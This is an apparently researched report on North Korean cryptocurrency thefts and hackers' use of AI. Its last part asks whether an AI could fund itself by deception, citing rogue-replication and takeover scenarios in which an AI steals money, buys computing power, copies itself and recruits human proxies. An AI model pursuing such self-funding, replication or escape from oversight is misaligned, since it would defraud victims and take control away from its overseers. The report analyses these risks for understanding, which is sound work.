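The larger gaps between estimates come from differences in which attacks each source attributes to North Korea. TRM Labs' *Category deep-dive* counted only attacks that TRM could attribute with a stated level of confidence. TRM's 2024 figure was about $540 million below Chainalysis', the widest gap between the two in any year. In 2021, Chainalysis' total was almost three times the UN panel's.

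The 2018 figure would roughly double if North Korea was behind that year's theft from Coincheck, a Japanese exchange. The *DPRK Crypto Threats Report*, by the security firm CertiK, lists the theft among North Korea's attacks and values it at $530 million. That is more than any of the 2018 totals in the table, so none of the three counts can include it at that price. Even CertiK's own chart gives only $456 million for the year.

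Monahan has also challenged thefts that MSMT attributes to North Korea "with a high degree of certainty". Protos' *CHART* (2025) reports that she thought four of them, including one of $41.5 million from the company SwissBorg, had nothing to do with North Korea. She also said that MSMT had confused two thefts from the Turkish exchange BTCTurk and that the 2024 one was linked to Russia. The five disputed thefts add up to about $134 million, or 5 per cent of the $2.84 billion that MSMT counted from January 2024 to September 2025. Even if she is right about all five, the total hardly changes, but the dispute shows that careful people disagree about cases governments describe as nearly certain.

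The attribution of the Binance theft matters most, because without that theft TRM's total would fall to $6.4 billion. Chainalysis' *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (2026) blamed TraderTraitor based on public ledger activity in the hours after the theft. The firm announced this about eight hours after the coins began to move, according to 品傳媒's timeline. Part of its evidence was that the stolen coins had mixed with coins taken from the exchange Bitget a month earlier. This is good reason to think the same people handled the money from both thefts, but it points to North Korea only if North Korea also robbed Bitget. The FBI and the Secret Service later reached the same conclusion and may have had other evidence.

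### The small thefts nobody counts

White (2026) points out in *It's always North Korea* that the totals include only known thefts that can be attributed to North Korea, so the real figure is probably higher. Many small thefts are never listed, and PC Gamer reports that individuals are less likely than companies to disclose a theft. It also quotes Tom Robinson of the tracing firm Elliptic, who says attributing thefts to North Korea "is not an exact science".

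Monahan tries to include small thefts from individuals and start-ups. According to CertiK, she had counted 263 incidents by early 2026, worth an estimated $6.75 billion. TRM has counted only 100, even though its count includes several large thefts that happened later.

Firms that count different incidents can report opposite trends. Chainalysis found 74 per cent fewer North Korean attacks in 2025 than in 2024, according to DL News, while CertiK recorded an increase from 62 to 79. Their totals for the amount stolen in 2025 are still close, at $2.02 billion from Chainalysis and $2.06 billion from CertiK, because most of the extra incidents CertiK counts are too small to change the total much.

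CertiK's own figures don't support its claim that the small thefts together rival the largest ones in value. In 2025 the Bybit theft came to $1.5 billion, and the other 78 incidents totaled about $560 million. The claim could be true only if most of the small thefts were missing from every list.

According to the FBI, FaceStealer, the fake video-call scheme, took $400 million. If TRM counted none of that, adding it would raise TRM's total by about 3 per cent. WaterPlum's $10.7 million would add less than 0.1 per cent. Leaving out small thefts badly distorts the number of victims, but probably not the total value.

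### The firms that do the counting

TRM and Chainalysis sell tracing software to police forces, tax agencies, banks and exchanges. Chainalysis advertises more than 1,500 customers, and both firms published their findings about Binance on websites that invite readers to request a demonstration. An alarming total helps them sell their software, and it also helps CertiK, which sells security services to cryptocurrency companies.

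The firms' commercial interest is a reason for caution, but there is little sign that it has inflated the totals. The firms compete, and anyone can check the movements of coins on a public ledger, so a firm that invented thefts would risk embarrassment. TRM has as much to gain from a high number as Chainalysis, yet its figures are usually lower. Commercial pressure may have more effect on presentation, such as whether a firm highlights the total, the share of all thefts or the average loss.

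The counts are also not independent, which is a more serious problem. MSMT compiled its list with Chainalysis and Mandiant, so its agreement with Chainalysis is weak confirmation. The UN panel, however, did its own investigations. The Record reported in 2024 that the panel was looking into 58 suspected thefts from 2017 to 2023, worth about $3 billion. For the same seven years, TRM's figures total $2.7 billion and Chainalysis' total $3.4 billion.

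If North Korea did rob Binance, the gross total for the larger thefts is probably accurate to within 20%. Totals for a single earlier year can be wrong by a factor of two or more.

### Half the total in one night

The takings are extremely uneven:

| | Thefts | Amount | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binance | 1 | $6.36 billion | |
| Bybit, Ronin, Bitget and DMM Bitcoin | 4 | About $2.7 billion | $685 million |
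| All the others | 95 | About $3.7 billion | $39 million |
| TRM's total | 100 | $12.8 billion | $128 million |

Even $39 million is much more than a typical theft brings in. MSMT's list for 2024 has 31 thefts with an average of $38 million, but the middle one, with fifteen larger and fifteen smaller, was worth only $5 million. Three thefts account for 70 per cent of the value, and one of those is PlayDapp at the disputed price. (The list also attributes nine thefts to disguised workers, more than the four that MSMT describes individually, but those nine come to only $23 million.)

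The average size of North Korea's past thefts is a poor guide to future ones, because a single theft can change it greatly. Before the Binance theft, the other 99 thefts TRM counted averaged about $65 million. The Binance theft was almost a hundred times as large and doubled the average. The average of a hundred heights or salaries is a better guide to the next hundred, because no single case can change it much.

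Chainalysis' best-known statistic has the same weakness. The firm says the average North Korean theft grew from $50.65 million in 2021 to $185.65 million in 2026, but that increase reflects one enormous theft, from Binance, rather than steady improvement by the hackers. Chainalysis' figures imply about 41 attacks in 2026, and the other 40 averaged only about $30 million, less than the 2021 average.

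North Korea's share of all the cryptocurrency that hackers steal depends almost as much on one theft. For 2026, TRM puts the share at 85 per cent and Chainalysis at nearly 89 per cent. Leaving the Binance theft out of both North Korea's takings and the world total lowers the share to about 44 per cent on TRM's figures and 56 per cent on Chainalysis's.

### The year before Binance

TRM counted $643 million in North Korean thefts from January to June 2026, according to RYT9's *แฮกเกอร์เกาหลีเหนือโกยเงิน 643 ล้านดอลลาร์จากการขโมยคริปโทฯ ครึ่งปีแรก*. Most of that came from two thefts in April, at the trading platform Drift and at KelpDAO, so nobody could have predicted the full-year total from the first-half figure.

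KelpDAO issues tokens to people who deposit ether, and its customers can move the tokens between networks. KelpDAO lost about $291 million, according to CertiK. Kim (2026), in *KelpDAO LayerZero Bridge Hack*, blames a single point of failure in the outside systems that verified those transfers. The program that held the coins had no flaw, but it accepted a confirmation that hackers had falsified.

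Doubling TRM's figure for the first half of 2026 would have given a forecast of about $1.3 billion for the year, less than in 2025. By the end of October the real total was nearly six times that. TRM's count for 2023 also roughly tripled after mid-August, from around $200 million (Schwartz, 2023, *North Korean cybercriminals have already stolen $200 million in crypto hacks*) to $600 million by the end of the year.

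On 24 September 2026, the crypto exchange Bitget detected unauthorised transfers from its hot wallets. *North Korean cybercriminals linked to $352M heist from crypto exchange Bitget* (Reddy, 2026) reports that the company first put the loss at $351.6 million and that its head blamed North Korea. The figure later rose to more than $387 million, according to Greig. This was the year's largest theft until the hackers robbed Binance five weeks later.

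The amount of money a company keeps within reach of one compromised system is a better guide to the next large theft than any average. That amount has little to do with how successful the hackers were the year before.

### Compared with North Korea's economy

South Korea's central bank estimates that North Korea's economy produced about 44 trillion won (about $32 billion) in 2024, and that the country exported about $360 million in goods. Both figures are outsiders' estimates because North Korea publishes few economic statistics.

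| | Amount | Compared with a year's recorded exports | Share of a year's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thefts in 2024, as MSMT counts them | $1.19 billion | 3 times | 4% |
| The Binance theft | $6.34 billion | 18 times | 20% |
| The part of the Binance theft that nobody has frozen | $3.4 billion | 9 times | 11% |

For comparison, a theft worth 20 per cent of a year's output would be several trillion dollars in the United States.

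Recorded exports understate what North Korea earns abroad because they leave out most of its arms sales. MSMT estimates that cryptocurrency thefts made up about a third of its foreign currency revenue in 2024, which would put that revenue at around $3.6 billion. The UN panel had earlier put the hackers' share at about half, as 이 notes. Thefts grew in 2024, but their share fell because North Korea was earning much more from Russia. MSMT thinks the thefts and weapons sales together probably brought in more than the country had earned before the UN tightened its sanctions in 2016 and 2017.

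The unfrozen coins from Binance are worth nearly as much as all the foreign currency North Korea took in during 2024. Even if launderers keep half, this one theft would bring in as much as the country normally earns from all its foreign business, legal and illegal, in about six months.

The takings also look large relative to the number of people involved. South Korea estimates that North Korea has 8,400 hackers. If each had accounted for an equal share of the 2024 thefts, that share would have been about $142,000, more than a hundred times North Korea's average income per person. In 2026 the figure would be about $880,000. The average for those who steal money must be higher. CertiK cites an older US Army estimate of about 7,000 people, which would raise both figures by a fifth.

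Averages per hacker are as misleading as averages per theft. A few people probably did most of the work in the Binance theft, and a thousand more hackers would not have brought in another $880,000 each.

### Compared with other criminals

North Korea steals far more per incident than other cryptocurrency hackers. CertiK counted 656 security incidents in 2025. Losses averaged $26 million in the 79 it attributed to North Korea and about $2.3 million in the other 577. The Bybit theft accounts for much of that difference, but without it the North Korean average would still be about $7 million, three times the average for the others.

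A Chainalysis report reprinted in Asia Times describes the same pattern for 2022 to 2025. North Korean thefts are concentrated in the highest value ranges, while those by other hackers are spread more evenly across sizes. Across the industry, three hacks accounted for more than two-thirds of all cryptocurrency stolen in 2025, according to Fortune (2025).

Most thieves operate on a far smaller scale. Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korea Steals Over $2bn in Crypto in 2025* reports that criminals of all kinds stole $713 million from individuals' wallets in 2025 in 158,000 thefts, averaging about $4,500 each. At that average, they would need about 1.4 million more thefts to match the amount stolen from Binance.

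Ransomware gangs, which lock a victim's files or threaten to publish them, also earn less. Chainalysis estimated that victims paid about $814 million in cryptocurrency ransoms in 2024. North Korea stole more than that in the same year by every count except TRM's, which is about the same. The hackers who robbed Bybit took nearly twice that total in one evening.

Fraudsters as a whole take far more money than North Korea does. Chainalysis estimates that cryptocurrency scams alone took at least $9.9 billion in 2024, more than seven times its estimate of what North Korea stole that year. But the scammers belong to many separate groups and have to persuade a great many people to send them money.

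North Korea's share of all cryptocurrency crime is smaller still. Chainalysis's *2025 Crypto Crime Report* estimates that criminals received $40.9 billion in cryptocurrency in 2024, including payments for drugs and other illegal goods. North Korea's thefts were about 3 per cent of that. The true share is probably lower, because such totals tend to grow as investigators identify more addresses used by criminals. Within a year, Chainalysis had raised its estimate for 2023 from $24.2 billion to $46.1 billion.

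The thefts from Bybit and Binance show what the most successful known group has achieved at its best. An ordinary criminal group with the same technical skill would probably earn much less, since its members must worry about arrest and may be unable to spend six months preparing for one theft. Even for North Korea's hackers, a typical theft brings in a few million dollars.

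## How much do the operations now rely on AI?

North Korean operatives use AI in most parts of their work, and some fake IT workers may be unable to do their jobs without it. But people still direct the operations, and it isn't clear that AI has increased how much North Korea steals or earns.

An AI company can read what its users typed, though only on its own service and only after it has linked an account to North Korea. Security firms have malware, files and fake profiles, and must judge whether AI produced them. Tracing firms see only coins moving on public ledgers. The quality of the evidence therefore varies a lot by task:

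| Task | Best evidence that North Koreans use AI | How direct it is |
|---|---|---|
| Doing the hired job | Workers' own requests to an AI model | Direct |
| Writing CVs and lures | The same requests, and files produced in bulk | Direct for CVs, mostly inferred for lures |
| Altering faces and voices | Pictures and videos that look AI-generated | Fairly direct for pictures, weaker for video |
| Writing malware | Prompts that hackers leaked by accident | Direct for a few tools |
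| Choosing targets | The speed and detail of approaches to victims | Inferred |
| Moving money | Patterns on public ledgers | Speculative |

### Doing the hired job

The strongest claim of dependence comes from Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, examined many accounts that it linked to disguised workers. Building the user-facing parts of websites made up 61 per cent of the accounts' activity, other programming 29 per cent, and preparing for job interviews 10 per cent. About 80 per cent of the use appeared to come from people who already had jobs.

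Anthropic concluded that the fake IT workers could not write code, fix bugs or communicate professionally without Claude. Its examples, labeled "simulated", include questions about how to use Outlook and what a colleague's message about a picnic meant.

Anthropic's records are direct evidence that the workers used AI to do their jobs, but weaker evidence that they couldn't have done them without it. Anthropic can't see what people do unaided, and honest programmers also ask AI for help with simple tasks to save time. Workers who need the least help would also appear least in the records. Anthropic's statement that these people held jobs at Fortune 500 companies rests on public reporting, not its own data.

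Disguised workers could keep good jobs before such tools existed. In the Chapman case, "WeiChong C." started a well-paid job seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. If AI has fundamentally changed anything, it is probably who can do this work. Anthropic points out that North Korea used to train its IT workers for years at elite universities, which limited how many it could send out.

### CVs, lures and fake companies

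The same users asked Claude to invent career histories, adapt CVs to job advertisements and help them during coding tests. Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (March 2026) describes similar use by two groups of disguised workers, Jasper Sleet and Coral Sleet.

Microsoft's *Tracking AI adoption in North Korean threat actor tradecraft* (2026) ranks the most active North Korean groups on a four-stage scale of AI use. According to IntelFusions' *North Korea's hackers have woven AI into daily operations* (2026), TraderTraitor, Jasper Sleet and Coral Sleet are at the top stage, meaning they use AI throughout their work. Microsoft found no group that was still only experimenting. It published the ranking on 29 October, the day of the Binance theft, so the ranking does not take the theft into account.

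Some of the evidence behind the ranking is circumstantial. Microsoft found more than 100 PDF lures that Andariel had made in August and September, with details specific to each target. The files' metadata showed that the hackers had produced dozens within minutes, and Microsoft thinks it is highly likely they used an AI platform. That inference is reasonable, but an ordinary mail-merge program can fill in names and job titles just as fast. The case for AI would be much stronger if the rest of the text also varied from file to file.

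In one week in June, TraderTraitor's hackers also posed as recruiters for three invented companies, each with its own websites and social media profiles. Microsoft infers from the campaign's speed and breadth that the hackers used AI to research targets and write to them. A bigger team could have done the same without AI, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence from the PDFs.

### Faces and voices

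The best-documented use of AI to disguise a person is generating still pictures. Google reported in November that suspected North Korean hackers had used fake recruiter profiles to approach people at cryptocurrency companies. According to *Backdoor über die Claude-Code-Konfiguration* (Cornelißen, 2026), Google considered the profile pictures recognisably AI-generated.

The use of AI for video is less certain. Microsoft reports only "possible" AI-generated voice and video by Emerald Sleet, its name for Kimsuky. The FaceStealer hackers still rely mainly on real recordings, which are probably more convincing than synthetic ones and take almost no effort to get once the hackers control a victim's webcam.

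### HexagonalRodent

The most detailed case of hackers using AI involves a group that the security firm Expel calls HexagonalRodent. In *Inside Lazarus*, Hutchins (2026) describes how its members send developers fake job offers and then coding tests that contain malware, much as WaterPlum does. Hutchins considers the group unsophisticated compared with TraderTraitor.

The investigation began in October 2025 with an infection at an Expel customer. Hutchins traced the hackers' servers and found a system that apparently let managers monitor their staff's performance. A configuration mistake exposed its database, which listed 26,584 cryptocurrency wallets from 2,726 infected computers. The records contained 31 campaign codes divided among six teams, so the group may have had about 31 operators.

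These operators used ChatGPT, the AI coding tool Cursor and AI website builders. They made websites for fake companies and invented whole leadership teams, often with AI-generated portraits, and they legally registered one of the companies in Mexico. They also accidentally leaked some of the prompts they had used to create two new hacking tools, which is much better evidence of AI use than a judgement based on style. But the group's main malware is older and its developers scrambled the code, so Hutchins could not tell whether they had used AI to write it.

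OpenAI told Expel that it had found only a few accounts and limited use of ChatGPT, and that its models had refused or redirected openly malicious requests. OpenAI has an interest in reporting little misuse, but its statement is consistent with Expel's finding of heavy AI use because the hackers also used other companies' products. Cursor blocked the hackers' accounts.

Press reports have overstated how much the hackers stole. The Record's *North Korean hackers siphon more than $12 million from crypto users* presents $12 million as the amount stolen. Hutchins gives that figure as the most the listed wallets could have held when the hackers recorded them in the first three months of 2026. Many owners protected their coins with hardware devices, and the database contained no private keys. Hutchins traced funds from at least 13 wallets to an address North Korea controls. That address has received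 $1.1 million since 2023, some of it perhaps from other operations.

WaterPlum offers a rough way to estimate the real figure. Its hackers took at least $10.71 million from at least 30,000 devices, or about $357 per device. At that rate, HexagonalRodent's 2,726 computers would have yielded just under $1 million, about 8 per cent of the headline figure. Divided among 31 operators over three months, that is about $10,000 a month each, which is the usual quota for a disguised worker. (The two campaigns use some of the same malware and may overlap, so their totals should not be added together.)

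Hutchins had argued that AI was unlikely to make malware much easier to develop, because language models reproduce well-documented techniques that security software is good at catching. He partly retracts this in the article, because HexagonalRodent's hackers attack individuals, whose computers often have no such software. Even on a few well-protected work computers, the malware raised no immediate alarm. Hutchins thinks this was luck, because the malware happened to look like a developer's normal activity.

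Help Net Security's *With AI's help, North Korean hackers stumbled into a near-undetectable attack* treats the group as an example of less skilled attackers using AI to do things they might not otherwise have been able to do. That may be true of the websites and the new tools, but several North Korean groups already used the main malware, and the fake coding test predates the group's known use of AI. It is hard to say how many of the 2,726 infections would have happened without AI.

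AI also helped some targets, who asked models to examine the coding tests, found the malware and publicly exposed the fake recruiters. The hackers responded by checking their tests with AI models before sending them out.

### Malware and hacking agents

Other reports suggest that North Korean hackers commonly use AI to write code, though most of these reports rely on judgements about the code's style. EconoTimes' *Suspected North Korean Group Turned Claude Code Settings Into Malware Route* (2026) says Google thought language models had probably written scripts used against the cryptocurrency companies. Microsoft thinks CryptoCore probably used AI in an August attack on software written in the programming language Rust, in which its malware was markedly better than its earlier tools.

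The attackers in Google's case also changed the settings of AI coding assistants inside the victims' projects, so that the assistants delivered malware to developers. As with the internal AI tool at Binance, the weakness was in the victim's own AI software. Hackers can benefit from AI this way even if they never use it themselves.

More recently, North Korean groups have begun using agents, AI systems that carry out a series of steps on their own. In March, Microsoft had seen only early experiments with agents, and it said that unreliability and operational risk were holding attackers back. By late October, Andariel and another North Korean group, Pearl Sleet, were using ARTEX, a free AI tool built for testing network security. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) says ARTEX speeds up work these attackers already did, such as exploring networks and attacking passwords.

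Neither group carried out the largest cryptocurrency thefts. Microsoft judges that people still direct North Korea's operations. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a system configured to find and exploit software flaws without human involvement, but Google has not attributed it to North Korea.

### Choosing targets

There is little direct evidence that AI picks the victims. In the June recruiting campaign, TraderTraitor seems to have used AI to research people it already wanted to reach. CyberScoop, citing Microsoft's March findings, reports that North Korean groups also use AI after a break-in to locate sensitive records and credentials. That could save hackers time in an unfamiliar company's systems, where they have to work out which employee or server controls the money.

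But hackers often don't need AI to find the people worth deceiving, as the approaches to Engineer B and Drift's contributors showed.

### Moving money, and the thefts of April

*Algorithms of Evasion* (Arnold, 2026), a paper for the British think tank RUSI, distinguishes AI that helps with one task in a sanctions-evasion scheme from AI that runs the whole scheme. It warns that AI can study patterns on a ledger and adjust how launderers mix their coins, but this warning isn't evidence that North Korea's launderers use AI this way. Arnold expects that, at least in the short term, AI will speed up known methods and launderers will still need middlemen and front companies.

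After the Binance theft, Elliptic judged that the launderers were using ordinary automation under human oversight. This seems right, since a simple program can move coins between wallets as fast as the launderers did. But Elliptic can't tell from a ledger whether AI helped write that program. And if the launderers were Chinese, any AI they used may not have been North Korea's.

TRM Labs made a stronger claim about the April thefts from Drift and KelpDAO, inferring from their sophistication that AI had helped the hackers. Sophistication is a poor sign of AI, because North Korean hackers had already carried out a very sophisticated theft at Bybit in February 2025, which published investigations explain without assuming the hackers used AI. The Drift theft also depended on intermediaries attending meetings in person, though AI may have helped the hackers prepare for them.

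TRM could still be right that the hackers used AI somewhere. The FBI blames TraderTraitor for the KelpDAO theft, and Microsoft puts that team at the top of its scale. It would be surprising if such a team had used no AI in a theft of this size. But no published evidence shows whether the theft would have failed without it.

### What AI companies can't see

The newest reports from Anthropic and OpenAI add little about North Korea. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Constantin's summary, *Anthropic's Claude misuse report* (2026), links the cases to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October, covers one Russian and one Iranian influence campaign.

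North Koreans may still be using these companies' models. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases, and a fake IT worker asking for help with a website is no longer novel. Bans may also have pushed some users elsewhere. When hackers from the Contagious Interview campaign opened four Claude accounts in October 2024, Anthropic banned two before anyone had typed a prompt, and the hackers abandoned the other two.

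North Korean operators can also avoid AI companies. The South Korean security firm Genians found that Kimsuky had set up software for running AI models on its own computers, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *North Korean Hacking Group Builds AI Tools for Cyberattacks, Report Says* (2026). No AI company can read those prompts or ban the user. If more groups do this, AI companies' records, the most direct source of evidence, will cover less of what the groups do.

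### More money or more people?

AI could increase North Korea's income by making skilled operators faster or by letting people with less training do the work, and it may well be doing both. Because of Anthropic's findings, the evidence for the second effect is stronger for the fake IT workers than for the hackers behind the largest thefts.

The totals don't show whether AI is helping. Excluding each year's largest theft, TRM's figures rise from roughly $0.4 billion in 2025 to $1 billion in the first ten months of 2026. A rise would be expected if AI were helping, but three thefts (Drift, KelpDAO and Bitget) account for nearly all of the $1 billion, so chance could easily explain it. MSMT estimated that the workers earned slightly less in 2024 than in 2023, even though AI tools had improved, but its range is too wide to show a modest change in either direction.

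Fortune's *North Korean IT worker infiltrations exploded* (2025) draws on CrowdStrike investigations that found the workers using AI. But counts of infiltrations are an imperfect measure of how much the operations rely on it, because investigators find more disguised workers when more employers look for them.

Better data would distinguish the two effects:

| What to measure | If AI mainly makes skilled operators faster | If AI mainly lets less skilled people take part |
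|---|---|---|
| Jobs or victims per operator | Rises | Stays about the same |
| Number of operators | Stays about the same | Rises |
| Training before the first job | Stays about the same | Becomes shorter |
| Work after losing access to AI | Becomes slower | Stops or becomes much worse |

Each time an AI company bans a group of these workers, it creates a small test of the last row. If employers saw the quality of the workers' code collapse that week, that would be strong evidence that the workers depend on AI. But a banned worker can quickly switch to another model, and the employer usually doesn't know that the worker is using a false identity.

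The database that Expel recovered could help with the first two rows because it shows how many computers each HexagonalRodent campaign infected and roughly how many people were involved. Comparing it with a similar record from a North Korean team working before 2023 would show whether each operator now infects more computers, but nobody has published such a record.

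## Could an AI fund itself by deception in the same way?

An AI could probably do much of what North Korea's hackers do to get into a company, and recent tests suggest that technical skill would not be the main obstacle. It would have more trouble keeping the money and finding somewhere safe to run.

The question is part of a wider dispute about AI risk. Some writers think people are hard to persuade, and that this limits what even a very intelligent AI could gain from them. Others reply that an AI would need to persuade only a few well-placed people.

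### The two sides

The online essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* presents both positions through an argument between its author and a friend. The friend thinks there is "mostly an efficient market for power", because people notice strange events, adapt and push back, whereas software stays vulnerable until someone fixes it. One commenter expects AI to surpass people at mathematics long before it surpasses them at persuasion. Persuading others has long helped humans to have children, the commenter argues, so evolution may have made us very good at it, as it never did with mathematics.

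*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of persuasion by language models, covers a similar scholarly debate about whether people are credulous or hard to fool. It cites the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, who thinks people are harder to fool than most of us assume. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (2024) argues mathematically that finding a persuasive message can take a great deal of computation. A comment on the online essay *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* compares AIs to technical advisers, who influence politicians but don't have their full trust.

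On the other side, *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that since dictators such as Lenin and Hitler could take over countries, an AI could do so through human proxies, backing several and concentrating on those who made progress. The AI might not need many followers at first if it could win over the head of an AI company. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio and colleagues (2025) also think that superhuman persuasion would matter most where a few people hold most of the power. They add that a rogue AI would need people for physical work until robots become as dexterous and common as humans.

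*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Karnofsky, 2022) imagines hundreds of millions of AIs, each about as capable as a person, that make money, buy property and recruit human allies through deception, threats or genuine promises. This scenario doesn't assume exceptional persuasion. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the stronger claim that people would lose control of a superhuman AI by default, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). Their case doesn't depend on fraud, since *Resources for Chapter 6* ("We'd Lose") on the book's website discusses technologies that such an AI might invent. Lawfare objects that they don't settle whether a misaligned AI would win.

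Several writers have suggested that an AI could raise money by crime. In 2023 METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, described a threat in which an AI makes money "through freelance work or cybercrime", buys computing power and copies itself, according to *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025). METR wrote about the idea again in 2024, calling it "rogue replication". The financial columnist Matt Levine joked that if you asked a superintelligence how to make money, it should answer "steal everyone's crypto" (Levine (2025), in *AI Can Steal Crypto Now*).

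### An argument from the thefts

The following argument doesn't come from any of these writers. It applies North Korea's record to their dispute:

1. North Korean hackers have taken billions of dollars after deceiving a few people.
2. They didn't need exceptional powers of persuasion, because they could keep trying until someone complied.
3. An AI could deceive people at least as well as they do.
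4. An AI could supply the other things the hackers relied on, or do without them.
5. An AI could keep and spend enough of the money to matter.

If all five are true, limits on persuasion would not stop an AI from gaining a great deal of money and access by deception.

### How much of the success was deception?

The hackers took billions after deceiving a few people. In the Bybit theft, they probably had contact with only one victim. But each large theft also required technical skill, time, people to launder the money, a refuge from foreign police, and a target whose money they could move out quickly.

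These factors multiply. Suppose a hacker has a one-in-ten chance of deceiving someone useful, an even chance of then reaching the money and an even chance of laundering it. The overall chance is 2.5 per cent, and it drops to zero if any one of the three does. It therefore makes little sense to credit deception with a fixed share of the takings. Cases in which one factor was weak are more informative:

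| What was weak | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Skill at laundering | The Munchables theft, 2024 | The thief cashed out $6,220 of $62.5 million and returned the rest |
| The target's exposure | Bangladesh Bank and an African bank, 2016 | The hackers kept at most $81 million of the $1.05 billion they tried to take |
| The victims' access to other people's money | WaterPlum's fake job interviews | At least $10.71 million, with about 7,000 wallets affected |
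| Safety from arrest | Christina Chapman, who hosted laptops in Arizona | Eight and a half years in prison |

The hackers used much the same deception to get into Bangladesh Bank and the games company Sky Mavis. They sent the bank a file presented as a CV and, reportedly, sent Sky Mavis one presented as a job offer. They stole far more from Sky Mavis, mostly because the money there was easier to move out.

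The cryptocurrency industry would be as vulnerable to an AI as it is to North Korea. But human thieves can exploit the same weakness. If companies fix it, either voluntarily or because frequent thefts force them to, both the AI and the thieves would have less opportunity to steal.

### The susceptible minority

An attacker who can try many people doesn't need to deceive most of them. Even if Mercier is right that the average person is hard to fool, an attacker could still succeed with the few who aren't, or with a careful person having a bad day.

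North Korea's victims also didn't have to change their minds about anything important. A developer who runs a coding test for a fake recruiter already believes that recruiters set coding tests. Much of the evidence that people resist persuasion concerns attempts to change their political or religious beliefs, which is harder than getting them to do something they consider routine. The effort of finding a persuasive message also matters less, because a fraudster can send the same message to thousands of people.

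But at least one of the susceptible people must have useful access. The table shows the chance of deceiving at least one person with access, assuming each is equally likely to fall for the deception, independently of the others.

| People with useful access | 1% chance each | 5% chance each | 20% chance each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| 5 | 5% | 23% | 67% |
| 50 | 39% | 92% | Almost 100% |
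| 500 | 99% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

Even a poor deceiver nearly always succeeds when fooling any one of 500 people would be enough, so being more persuasive hardly helps. Success depends mostly on persuasive skill when there are only one or five possible targets.

A thief is usually near the bottom of this table because it doesn't matter which company the money comes from. North Korea's hackers could approach engineers at Binance, Bitget, Drift and many other firms. An AI that had to win over the head of one particular company would be in the top row, where limits on persuasion matter most. It would also have to keep that person's loyalty, while a thief needs a victim's trust only until the victim opens a malicious file. The thefts are therefore good evidence that a poor persuader can get money, but weak evidence that an AI could take control of an institution by influencing its leader.

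### How well can AI persuade people?

The largest comparison of AI with skilled human persuaders is a British study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In three of them, an AI or a human argued for a position on British policy. The AIs moved opinion 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters, four of whom had been world champions, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. The researchers also estimated the persuasiveness of 275 people in the first two experiments, and no estimate was above the AIs' average.

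In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence compared with a conversation on an unrelated topic, while talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence.

The effects had faded by September, when the researchers went back to the participants. Among those who answered again, the AIs' effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect an effect from the human persuaders or any effect on donations. Jack Clark had called the results definitive in June, before this follow-up (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*). The fading hardly matters for a theft, because the victim has to be convinced for only a few minutes, but it matters more for recruiting an accomplice who must stay loyal for months.

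It isn't clear that the AIs' advantage would help a fake recruiter, because it seems to have come from how much information they could produce, and a recruiter who asks for a coding test doesn't need many facts. The AIs made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers held them to human speed and length, they made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The finding about false claims is more relevant to fraud, since participants' sense that the other party had lied was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false (a correlation of 0.05).

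Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether an AI could get an engineer to run an unknown program on a work computer. Their participants were paid volunteers who could lose at most £1. The persuaders were strangers who used only text. The study therefore can't show how well an AI would do in a scheme like FaceStealer, where the hackers appear on a video call as the victim's friend.

Still, an AI would only need to deceive people as well as North Korea's current operators do. WaterPlum's recruiters infected at least 30,000 devices using fairly ordinary messages, and North Korean teams already use AI to write CVs and invent companies. Current models could probably hold the text conversations in such a scheme at least as well as a typical North Korean operator.

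### How well can AI break into a network?

On 1 December 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute reported a test on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says that both OpenAI models compromised the network in every completed run, without human help. The testers had not planted a way in, so the models had to find their own. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. No model had beaten the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network until April that year.

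GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Thesis9 cautions that the testers had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching, and a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start.

A real exchange does have people watching, and after getting into Binance, the hackers still had to find the service that signed transfers and then move the coins. Zero Energy didn't test whether a model could deceive an employee or launder money. But it shows that anyone who can run such a model without its safeguards can now move through a fairly secure network for the price of a cheap hotel room, an ability North Korea has built up over many years.

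This ability could also reduce the need for deception. North Korea's hackers approach employees because this is often the easiest way into a well-defended company. An AI that found a technical way in would have to deceive fewer people, perhaps none, so limits on persuasion would be an even weaker guide to how much it could steal.

### Patience and accomplices

The Drift hackers spent about six months on one target. An AI doesn't get bored or need a salary, but it would have to follow a plan for that long without losing track of it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) judged that autonomous replication would require an AI to complete tasks lasting weeks. At the time, GPT-5 could complete software tasks of about two and a quarter hours with a 50% success rate. Newer models can manage much longer tasks, but not yet ones as long as a six-month deception involving several people.

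An AI would gain more from being copied than from thinking faster, since each copy could talk to a different engineer. Speed would help less because the AI would still have to wait for its victims to act, for example for an engineer to come to an interview.

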